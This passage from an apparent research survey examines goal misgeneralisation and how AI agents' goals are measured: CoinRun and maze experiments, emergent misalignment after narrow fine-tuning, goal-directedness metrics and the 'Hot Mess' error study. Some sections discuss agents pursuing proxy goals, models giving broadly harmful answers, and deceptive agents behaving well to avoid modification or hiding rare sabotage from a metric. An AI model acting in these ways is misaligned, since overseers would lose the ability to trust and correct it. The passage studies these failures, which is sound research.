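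Evan Hubinger proposed this design in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a list of experiments he hoped others would take up. He suggested training agents in environments where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, and looking especially for agents that competently pursue a proxy, an objective that correlates with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. He also suggested varying the network's size and inductive biases to see whether agents pursued different proxies.

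Another proposal on his list would test whether training tends to produce written-in or pointed-to goals. During training, the agent's observations would include its reward from the previous step. Researchers would then alter this display so that it no longer matched the original reward. An agent with a pointed-to goal should follow the altered display, while one with a written-in goal should keep pursuing the original reward or do badly on both.

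### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

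Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this happens by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents hit the visible coin more often than this, so the coin did have some influence on them.

A small change to the training data largely removed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it in the test, and a higher percentage helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

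A maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it later ignored cheese in other places. They then trained agents with the cheese spread over increasingly large regions around that corner, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of contrary evidence needed to change an agent's goal roughly measures the strength of the bias. Counting the agents that misgeneralise without contrary evidence would not reveal this difference between the two games.

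*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a different remedy. A standard agent misgeneralised as before, but one that used the ACE method ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") learned to pursue the coin. The ACE agent continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, without information about reward there. The standard agent did not learn in those levels, so the comparison does not isolate a difference in inductive bias.

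### Ruling out other explanations

The CoinRun agent's behaviour fitted more than one proxy. It could have been going right or heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time, which supports "go right" as the proxy.

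The same test showed that two parts of the agent's network, the actor and the critic, had learned different proxies. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Both are outputs of the same network, share most of its layers, and were trained together on the same rewards. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But the actor moved the agent on through the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have got it wrong.

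Proxies can also arise when a goal and a means to it are both present in training. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this proxy because keys offered more frequent feedback than chests.

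An experimenter must also distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that is lost. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal, or the path was produced by a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the test reward is low but the goal is the better explanation. In a test on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid, paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent rather than a device, compared with about 7% for random paths. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In practice, experimenters usually check how quickly the agent reaches any of the objects.

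### Colour, shape and chance

In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where the line blocked its way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young found.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agent favoured the gem over the line. They found that the game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have favoured the gem partly because the gem was visible more often. They corrected this and simplified the mazes, which cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours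 on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They could then train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes, or runs through a maze.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. A trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random took 96. When competent agents headed for one object, they stepped on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference.

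Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. The researchers attributed this to how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either grid. One that relies on the green grid will detect green objects but not red ones, whatever their shape. An experimenter who tested it with a green line and a yellow gem might conclude that it had learned to seek lines.

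To check this, they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape mattered somewhat.

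Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains ten agents has about a 2% chance of seeing one.

These results mean that the bias of a training process is a distribution over goals, and that it takes many runs to estimate how often the rare ones occur. "Colour" and "shape" may also be the wrong categories, because the agents used features that people do not normally think of as separate. If a test includes only the experimenter's categories, agents will be classified under them even when they use other features.

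### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly held the training constant and varied the seed, whereas Brown and Young varied the training. Brown and Young used 12 training objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent on each object, then trained copies of every agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which made 12 + 96 = 108 agents. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, a second object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298. They give the same number, 190, for unique training pipelines, or sequences of stages.

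The 276 test environments covered every pair of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that had never been a target. Brown and Young's preference scores were 89.73% accurate, excluding near-ties. This accuracy shows how consistent an agent's choices are. Predicting those choices from the agent's training history is harder.

Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature shows how much that feature influenced the agents' choices. After one stage of training, crosses had the most influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least. The agents generally preferred shape over colour, but even within one architecture this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

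Across the agents trained in two stages, preferences from the first stage often survived the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. Agents that had encountered a wider variety of features in training also pursued more of the test objects.

When the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it learned much less about the new feature. A likely explanation is that an agent that already heads for red things will reach most red rings in the second stage without knowing anything about rings, so it has little reward left to gain by learning the shape. Training curves support this explanation. When the target changed, performance often dropped and then recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop at all, because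 the new target had a feature that the agent already pursued.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training pipeline alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden quantities, one for each colour and shape. It simulates how training would change these ten quantities and works out the agent's preferences from the result. For a stage with no distractor, the simulation has an approximate solution:

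w_new = w_old + [(v* − φ·S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

- φ describes the training object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for every other feature.
- w is the list of ten hidden quantities.
- S is the saliency matrix. Its diagonal shows how readily agents learn to value each feature, and its other entries allow training on one feature to affect the value of another.
- φ·Sw is the value of the object to the agent. The higher it is, the more likely the agent is to go to the object.
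- v* is the value that the object reaches by the end of the stage.
- ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in Sᵀφ.

The term in square brackets measures how far the object's value falls short of the target. The formula gives the smallest change to w that closes this gap. Geometrically, the settings of w that give the object the value v* form a flat surface, and training projects w onto it by moving w to the nearest point. A second stage of training projects w again, starting from where the first stage ended.

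For example, suppose that the saliency is 2 for each shape and 1 for red, that features don't affect one another, that w starts at zero, and that v* is 5. The agent first trains on a red cross. Sᵀφ has a 1 for red and a 2 for cross, so ‖Sᵀφ‖² is 1 + 4 = 5. The gap is also 5, so the term in square brackets is 1, and w becomes 1 for red and 2 for cross. Multiplying by saliency again gives the value of each feature, which is 1 for red and 4 for cross. The cross is twice as salient as red but gets four times as much of the value, because saliency affects both how fast w grows and how much w contributes to the value.

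The agent then trains on a red ring. The ring starts with a value of 1 because it is red, which leaves a gap of 4. Dividing by 5 gives 0.8, so w rises by 0.8 for red and by 1.6 for ring. The feature values are now:

- cross: 4
- ring: 2 × 1.6 = 3.2
- red: 1.8

If the agent chooses between a blue cross and a blue ring, the cross's value is 0.8 higher. Ignoring episodes in which the agent reaches neither object, it goes to the cross with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The agent still prefers crosses, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. It would prefer a red cross, with a value of 5.8, to the red ring it has just trained on, with a value of 5. The second stage doesn't correct this preference because the two objects never appear together.

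An agent that trained only on the red ring would have a value of 4 for ring and 1 for red. The earlier stage therefore weakened what the agent learned about rings and strengthened its preference for red, as Brown and Young observed in their real agents. Reversing the order of the stages would give a value of 4 for ring and 3.2 for cross, so the preference would reverse. If the second target were a blue ring, it would share no feature with the red cross, so its starting value would be zero and the order would make no difference. The order effects in Brown and Young's real agents followed the same pattern.

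The numbers in this example are made up, but Brown and Young also fitted the model to their agents. The fitted strength of each feature, which combines both effects of saliency, was 8.9 for cross, about 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Diamond is weaker than red, which is consistent with the behaviour of the agent trained on a red diamond.

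### How well the predictions work

Brown and Young compared their model with several others. One treated the two stages as simultaneous, so it accounted for which objects an agent had trained on but not their order. Another used only the last stage. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so a loss of zero would mean they match exactly.

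| Model | Loss when fitted to all agents | Loss on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents | Correct predictions of the preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | none |

The accuracy figures come from models fitted to all the agents, so they don't show how well the models predict the behavior of new ones. On agents from pipelines left out of the fitting, the loss was 0.153 for latent policy gradients and 0.155 for the order-blind model, a difference smaller than the statistical error. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy fell to 79.0% for latent policy gradients and 78.6% for the order-blind model. Part of the higher accuracy therefore comes from predicting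 how often agents reach either object.

The comparison is much stronger evidence that the first stage matters than that the order of the stages does. A model that leaves out the first stage does clearly worse than the full model, but one that leaves out the order does almost as well. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not yet capture this effect properly. The full model's advantage is larger when it predicts two-stage agents from one-stage agents, which is some evidence that simulating the training steps is useful. Across all agents, scoring every object separately for each agent would still have reduced the loss to 0.092, so much about individual agents remains unpredicted.

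The evidence also comes from one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers. Brown and Young reply that their many similar pipelines partly substitute for repeated runs. These pipelines help estimate averages, such as the influence of crosses, but they can't show whether a particular agent is typical of its pipeline.

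Choosing the features is a harder problem. Brown and Young knew which colours and shapes they had put in the mazes, and their formula assumes that the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. If a network relied on something else, such as the number of dark pixels, the formula would attribute the effect to whichever listed features correlated with it. For a language model, there is no obvious list of features to start from.

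### Narrow training and broad changes in language models

Experiments on language models follow a looser version of the same design. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which means they trained existing models further, on a small dataset of insecure code. The resulting models could give misaligned answers even to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored" (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. The training examples are ambiguous in the same way as the red crosses, because they fit both a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well and a model that behaves badly in general.

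*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before publication found the broad outcome highly surprising. Intuition was therefore a poor guide to which generalisation the training would favour.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later found that general misalignment was more stable and more efficient than misalignment confined to the training topic, and much easier to reach. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, adds that the general solution consistently achieved a lower loss on the narrow training data. If the general solution also fits the data better, its frequency cannot all be due to bias.

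Zhang and colleagues checked whether a different training schedule would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, on risky financial advice, and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss than the other but gave better answers to general questions. A large gap would have pointed to an alternative solution that was less broadly misaligned. The largest gap was small, and it shrank as they collected more test answers, as one would expect from sampling noise. The outcome therefore showed little sign of path dependence in this set-up. The experiment used only one model and one dataset, and the researchers cannot tell whether the runs all found the same solution or several equally misaligned ones.

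Brown and Young's first-stage agents in the maze experiments started from random weights, whereas these language models had already had safety training, and further training might erase some of it. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the most down-voted. Both led to broad misalignment, although the down-voted answers caused more. Since even the highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, emergent misalignment may be partly a loss of earlier training and only partly a harmful tendency learned from the new examples.

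The original pretrained model also affects which questions a fine-tuned model answers badly. On a set of 1,414 everyday questions, Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 between the harmlessness of a fine-tuned model's answers and that of the pretrained model's answers. They could also predict 20–50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning from the pretrained model's internal activity as it read each question. Pretraining therefore seems to leave a bias that shapes the results of later training, but the fine-tuning data matters too, because different datasets led to different patterns of bad answers.

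In December 2025, Betley and colleagues named a related effect "weird generalisation", in which narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data leads to a broader change in behaviour. The definition does not require the behaviour to be harmful, so emergent misalignment could be one case of a more general tendency to extend a narrow pattern too far.

These results are weaker evidence about goals than those of the maze experiments. Zhang and colleagues used other language models to score written answers to questions. A model that gives harmful advice on many topics has changed broadly, but it need not be steering towards any particular outcome. Showing that it has a goal in the behavioural sense would require putting it in different situations where it could act, and finding that its actions kept leading to the same result.

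### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised the inductive bias probe, which measures the bias that a trained network brings to its next task. The probe tests whether the network is biased towards a given world model, meaning a rule that assigns every input to an underlying state.

In one of their tests, the state is a position on a line with five places. Each input is a sequence of moves that starts at place 1, where R means one step right, L means one step left, and a third symbol means no movement. The sequences "R" and "R, R, L" both end at place 2, so they have the same state. The researchers first train a network to predict the next move in such sequences. They then carry out the probe:

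1. They assign each place a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on a small number of sequences with the corresponding labels.
3. They record which labels it gives to sequences it has not seen.
4. They repeat this many times with new random labels.

No single answer to an unseen sequence need be correct, because the small dataset may not include its place. But a network that learns in terms of places should give "R" and "R, R, L" the same label each time, whatever that label is. Vafa and colleagues express this with two measures:

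R-IB = P(same label | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different states)

A network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and zero on D-IB, so both metrics are needed. The researchers report results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

On the five-place line, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time. The networks did less well on the two measures of bias, R-IB and D-IB. A transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Mastering the training task did not mean that a network would use the places on the line to learn something new.

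The results were worse for the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. A transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for one without that training, so training on the game had not increased its bias towards the board state. Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The network was biased towards legal moves because its original task had required that information.

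In the most elaborate test, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits predicted planets' future positions almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. The same procedure recovered the correct law when they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities.

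The probe uses only a network's behaviour to detect what information the network relies on when it learns a new task. Reading information out of the network's internal activity cannot show this, because that activity might contain the position of every Othello piece without the network relying on it. The probe's weakness is that a researcher has to propose a world model first. A low score shows that the network's bias does not match the proposed model, but finding out what it does match takes further tests, such as the one with legal moves.

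Vafa and colleagues did not test for goals, but one could adapt their method to a maze agent. A researcher could test whether an agent trained on red crosses learns in terms of shape by assigning random rewards to the shapes, fine-tuning copies of the agent on a few objects, and checking whether each copy then treats a blue ring and a green ring alike. A high score would show that the agent sorts objects by shape when it learns, but not that it seeks crosses, because an agent that avoided crosses could sort objects the same way.

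## What can behaviour alone show about an agent's goals?

An experiment that offers a trained agent two objects can show which one it favours, but not how strongly its actions are directed at any goal or how it stores that goal. Researchers have devised numerical measures of goal-directedness and proposed behavioural tests of how goals are stored. They have also proved that some questions about an agent's goals can't be settled from behaviour, even by an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

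### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified this idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

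Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and then moves towards it or away from it. The proposed goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn the utility function into a prediction. Each action gets a probability proportional to e^(β × its expected utility), where β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it picks the better action more and more reliably.
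2. Find the β whose predictions best fit the mouse's actual moves.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to each move, and average the results.
4. Subtract the same average for a prediction of pure chance, which for two actions is ln ½, or −0.693.

The formula in step 1 describes the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, so using it requires no assumption about the mouse beyond that average.

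Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best β is ln 3, or about 1.1, which predicts exactly that rate. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, so MEG is −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.693, one that goes 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

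One can read the score as an amount of evidence. Each decision by the 90% mouse typically multiplies the odds that it is pursuing the cheese, rather than moving at random, by e^0.368, or about 1.4. Ten decisions multiply them by about 40. Scores add up over decisions, and the maximum for each decision is the logarithm of the number of available actions. An agent can therefore score higher in a long maze than in a single choice, and raw scores from different environments are hard to compare.

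If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can search through many utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this in CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid in which an agent has to reach the far corner without being blown off a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into the best possible policy, the score fell towards zero.

They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge of the corner. The agent still acted optimally, but the score for the official goal fell, because many policies do well on an easy task and success is then weak evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the goal area, so it looked as if it wanted only those squares. A search for the best-fitting goal can therefore return a narrower goal than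 the one that produced the behaviour.

### What the score depends on

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.693, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that such agents could get a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

MEG doesn't separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence an outcome only through some intermediate state, it appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. For example, if an agent can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, any goal-directedness it shows towards the outcome must also appear towards tomorrow's state. An observer can therefore look for evidence of the later goal without waiting a week, but a high score for a state doesn't show that the agent pursues that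 state for its own sake.

The findings also depend on which variables the observer considers. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. An observer can also miss a goal by leaving out the relevant variable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents relied on individual colour channels, which an observer who considered only "yellow" and "line" would not have found.

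The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters. Two agents that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment, which can give them very different scores. Goals that predict the same actions throughout training receive the same score there, so MEG cannot replace out-of-distribution tests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network might identify its goals more reliably, but they consider behavioural methods more practical for now.

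Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more basic objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If a goal-directed agent is one that does as well as possible at a goal, then every agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In a grid without cheese, for example, no policy gets any cheese, so wandering at random does as well as any other policy. MEG avoids this result because it is zero for outcomes the agent cannot influence. But a person who searches the wrong house for a lost ring is still searching for the ring, even though they cannot find it there. Rajcic and Søgaard use the example of a mouse that collects black holes to argue that whether an agent counts as goal-directed in such cases depends on which things the observer believes exist.

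This objection matters little when the agent and the observer agree on what is in the maze, as with crosses and rings. It matters more when the agent's beliefs about the world are wrong or very different from ours, because MEG calculates expected utility from how the environment really works, not from what the agent believes.

### Correcting for capability

Rajcic and Søgaard also want a measure to distinguish an agent's orientation towards a goal from its ability to reach it. A language model with a billion parameters can do more than one with five, whatever either is directed at. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to make this separation by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities:

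GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average. A model would reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities, but it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random choices that it achieves, which is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

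The middle number, 17 cm, is the hard one to find. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into parts and tested them separately. In the tower task, a model could measure a block's height as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate required several. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks it believed to be tallest. They used the simulated builder's average result as the performance expected of a model that fully used its capabilities.

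They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The length of the preceding text didn't explain the drop in performance.

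The score differed from plain ability. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, so its score was lower. The ranking of the models was similar across four tasks and largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its measured abilities would allow.

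The method assumes that a small task requires less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model is careless even when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish on time, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the stated goal or from strong pursuit of another one.

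### Coherent preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. No utility function fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gambles provide a stricter test, because a model that obeys expected utility should value an even chance of A or B halfway between A and B.

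Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. They conclude that value systems emerge in these models and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control more autonomous ones.

The measured result is narrower than that conclusion because stated preferences show what a model answers when asked, not what it brings about when it can act. Mazeika and colleagues themselves ask whether models merely parrot opinions. Coherence doesn't rule that out, since people's written opinions are fairly coherent and a more capable model should be better at reproducing that coherence. Even when the choices are real actions, coherence can arise without a deeper value system. Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly coherent preferences after training on one or two objects. Evidence for a goal in the behavioural sense would have to link the stated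 preferences to actions, for example by showing that a model gives up some success on its assigned task to bring about an outcome it ranked highly.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach looks at how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, whereas a disorganised one should make different mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

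error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always chooses the same wrong option, and 1 if the average answer is right and all the error comes from scatter.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning steps or actions that a task took. Difficulty could also explain this rise, because hard questions take longer, so the researchers divided the answers to each science question and the attempts at each programming task into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent,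 although accuracy was similar in both.

Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser step by step as it moved towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the correct objective sooner than the ability to follow it over many steps. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number, but an agent acting in the world usually cannot repeat a step and average the results.

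They conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, which could produce consistent errors that persist as models improve.

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with a tiny error can score very high, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores zero. RobertM also thinks most of the experiments on model size show larger models being as coherent as smaller ones, or more so. In the comments, members of the research team accept that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that parts of an accompanying blog post were sloppy, but they defend the paper's main claim that greater capability does not consistently make errors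 more coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments do not determine the conclusion, and *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the ratio combines failures with different causes and remedies.

RobertM adds that the study largely leaves out deceptive agents. The reply was that a deceptive agent would consistently achieve an unwanted outcome, so its deception would show up as bias. But how much of the error counts as bias depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 90% of runs and the same harmful answer in the other 10%. With the Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues used, the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance 0.18, so error-incoherence is 90%. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over three options, error-incoherence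 would be about 93%. The measure would therefore barely distinguish rare, deliberate sabotage from rare, random slips.

The study is therefore good evidence about how the tested models' errors vary between attempts, but weaker evidence about goals, since a model can pursue one goal throughout an attempt and a different one in the next.

### Testing how a goal is stored

None of these measures distinguishes a goal that training wrote into an agent from one that points to something in the world. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes a test that is meant to do so. The agent sees its reward among its observations, through what he calls a reward side-channel, and the experimenter changes what it shows after training. For example, an agent that used to earn reward for reaching red crosses might now see a high number only when it reaches a blue ring. Switching to blue rings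 would suggest that the agent's goal points to the displayed reward, and not switching would suggest that the goal was written in by training. Hubinger recommends giving the agent a memory so that it can add up rewards over time.

He gives no prediction for a deceptive agent. If such an agent behaves well only to avoid modification, it should pursue whichever reward it believes its trainers are using, so it could produce either result.

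Hubinger also proposes two comparison groups, one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance what reward each action would bring. These would help show whether the display itself causes the change in behaviour. The result would still depend on inductive bias. If red crosses always bring reward in training, the agent needs no information from the display and may never learn to use it. Pursuing the new reward also doesn't prove that the agent has an internal goal, since a simple habit of repeating whatever raised the displayed reward would have a similar effect. He reported no results for the test.

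Psychologists have long used a comparable test on animals, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which the rat finds unpleasant. The rat then returns to the lever, but no food arrives, so it cannot learn from new rewards. If it had been pressing the lever to get the food, it should now press less, but if pressing has become a habit, it should carry on, because nothing has made the pressing itself less attractive.

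*Predictive representations* (2024) reports that rats tend to stop pressing the lever for devalued food if they have had moderate training, but to continue if they have had extensive training. Damage to different parts of the brain can also shift behaviour in either direction. For example, *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes animals whose actions remain sensitive to devaluation when the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, is disrupted. A rat can thus press the lever to get the food early in training and out of habit later, while its behaviour before devaluation looks much the same.

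The planner and the reflex agent from the maze example would differ in the same way. If someone could make red crosses worthless to the planner, it would stop seeking them in every maze at once. The reflex agent would keep going to them until further training had changed its rules one by one. Devaluation is close to a behavioural test of encapsulation because it changes the value of an outcome and checks whether the agent uses its skills differently as a result.

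This test is hard to carry out on an ordinary trained agent, however. The policy runs without any reward after training, so setting the reward for red crosses to zero doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. If researchers let the agent learn from the new reward, they are retraining it. With a language model, researchers can avoid this problem by telling the model that something has lost its value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training a language-model agent by the consequences of its actions, then either telling it that an outcome is now worthless or setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it.

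The same paper warns that devaluation tasks are simple and that an agent could solve them in many ways, so the experiment would also need interventions on the agent itself. In studies of human patients, for example, some patients continue to respond after devaluation, which could mean that their habits are unusually strong. But they also knew less about which response led to which outcome, so they may not have known enough to act on the change in value.

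*The LoCA Regret* (2020) applies a related test to trained AI agents, measuring how well an agent adapts its behaviour after a local change in its task. An ideal planner would combine the new information with what it already knows about the rest of the environment. The researchers tested MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, on a simple task in which a car has to climb a hill. MuZero adapted much better than an algorithm without such a model, but still fell well short of the ideal. Even an agent with built-in planning may therefore fail to transfer a change in value to all of its behaviour. Unlike devaluation, however, this test lets the agent keep learning, so it measures how quickly the agent adapts rather than whether it can adapt without practice.

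### The planner and the reward

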